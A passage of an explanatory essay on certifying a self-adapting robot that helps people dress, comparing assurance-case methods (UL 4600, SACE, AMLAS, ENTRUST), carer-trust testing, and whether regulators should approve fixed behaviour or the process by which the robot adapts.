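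The manufacturer could use a trust model to predict whether carers will stay within that 60%. It would need evidence for both response rates, and would have to test the model's predictions over months of real use, on carers whose data had not gone into the model. Even if the average met the limit, users with highly trusting carers would be stuck in 1.5% of sessions.

The current response rate is much easier to establish. If 14 typical carers who did not know about the test each noticed a staged pause, that would support a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. The trust model is needed only to argue that the rate will stay high next year. Repeating the staged pauses every few months would probably be more convincing than the model, and would show when the rate was no longer high.

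An assurance case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that its safety case had missed important dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore look for reasons each claim might be false instead of only checking that evidence is attached.

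### Four ways to organise the evidence

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and similar products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that the case must address but does not set a maximum accident rate. It also requires measurable indicators of whether the case's claims remain true in use. For the dressing robot, one such indicator would be the proportion of staged pauses that carers notice. Because UL 4600 is written for unsupervised products, a supervisor's overtrust is largely outside its scope.

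SACE, a method from the University of York, gives more guidance on how to construct the argument. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) divide the method into eight stages, from defining the operating context to verification. One stage covers what happens when the system leaves its intended context, for example when a dressing robot's user stops cooperating or the carer goes out. Engineers could include assumptions about trust in the operating context, but they would still need evidence for those assumptions.

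A companion method called AMLAS covers the machine-learning components. Chance and colleagues note that it is based on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use. AMLAS could support an argument for a trust estimator that the manufacturer trains and then leaves unchanged, but it is less suitable for one that keeps learning from its user.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the system into layers that need different kinds of evidence. The lowest layer contains fast reactions, such as limiting the force on the sleeve. The middle layer follows explicit rules, such as stopping when the user asks. The top layer applies general principles when the rules conflict or do not cover a situation. This division makes it easier to see which decisions existing methods can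 verify. Trust does not fit into a single layer, because it can affect both what the user requests and how the robot should weigh those requests.

These three approaches mostly leave engineers to revise the case when the system changes. ENTRUST, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018), automates part of this work. Its assurance case has gaps for evidence that depends on the system's current configuration. When conditions change, the system uses a model checker to find a configuration that meets the requirements, then fills the gaps with the new results.

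ENTRUST was demonstrated on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to take enough accurate measurements without using too much energy. If a sensor deteriorated, the vehicle could change its speed or use other sensors. If it could not find a suitable configuration in time, it had to stop.

ENTRUST could detect when a dressing robot no longer met a claim in its dynamic assurance case. In the earlier calculation, a user who usually failed to free the sleeve pushed the rate of abandoned sessions above the permitted 10%. The case could record this as soon as the robot's estimates reflected the change in the user's behaviour. But ENTRUST updates the evidence in the case and does not update its reasoning. If nobody had considered that carers might stop responding, the updated case would still leave that out.

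### Should regulators approve the robot or the way it adapts?

One view is that regulators should approve only behaviour that is fixed or stays within fixed limits. Then the approved robot and the one in use are the same in every way that matters for safety. An investigator can tell which version was running, and old test results remain relevant. But a robot whose behaviour is fixed cannot adjust to a user whose shoulder gets worse, and her own behaviour may still change.

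The alternative is to approve the process by which the robot changes. Chance and colleagues want assessment to continue after deployment, and point out that most existing standards assume engineers can define the requirements completely before the system goes into use. Sartaj and colleagues similarly want verification to provide assurance after each adaptation, with a traceable link between high-level requirements and the software.

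The FDA already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under its 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, including some that the device makes automatically. This is a limited form of process approval, because the plan has to specify the changes.

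European machinery law also allows for planned changes. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. Planned adaptations are therefore part of the original assessment, which makes that assessment very important. When preparing the new rules, the European Commission was concerned about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

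The Regulation's three routes for assessing self-evolving safety functions differ in what the notified body examines. In a type examination, the notified body approves a design, and the manufacturer ensures that each robot matches it. This makes sense for a learning robot only if the approved design covers all the behaviour the robot may learn. In unit verification, the notified body examines a single robot, but the result may become outdated as that robot learns. Full quality assurance is closer to approving a process, because the notified body examines how the manufacturer designs, builds and tests its products.

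Process approval can let risk build up. Suppose an approved process accepts any update that is at most 5% riskier than the previous version. After 20 updates, the robot could be 2.65 times as risky as the original (1.05²⁰), even though every update passed. Checking each version's risk against the original limit would prevent this, so process approval still needs some fixed limits.

The choice is therefore partly about what to keep fixed. It seems sensible to fix the limits on force and speed, the right to stop the robot, and the checker that accepts or rejects adaptations. The robot could then use an approved process to adjust its explanations, the timing of its movements and the path of the sleeve. An independent body should probably examine the checker, because a mistake in it could affect every later adaptation.

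Neither kind of approval accounts for changes in people unless it includes a condition about them. For example, the dressing robot's approval could lapse if carers noticed fewer than 80% of staged pauses in a yearly test. The AI requirements due by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale. Those rules could provide a legal basis for such a test if the robot contains high-risk AI.
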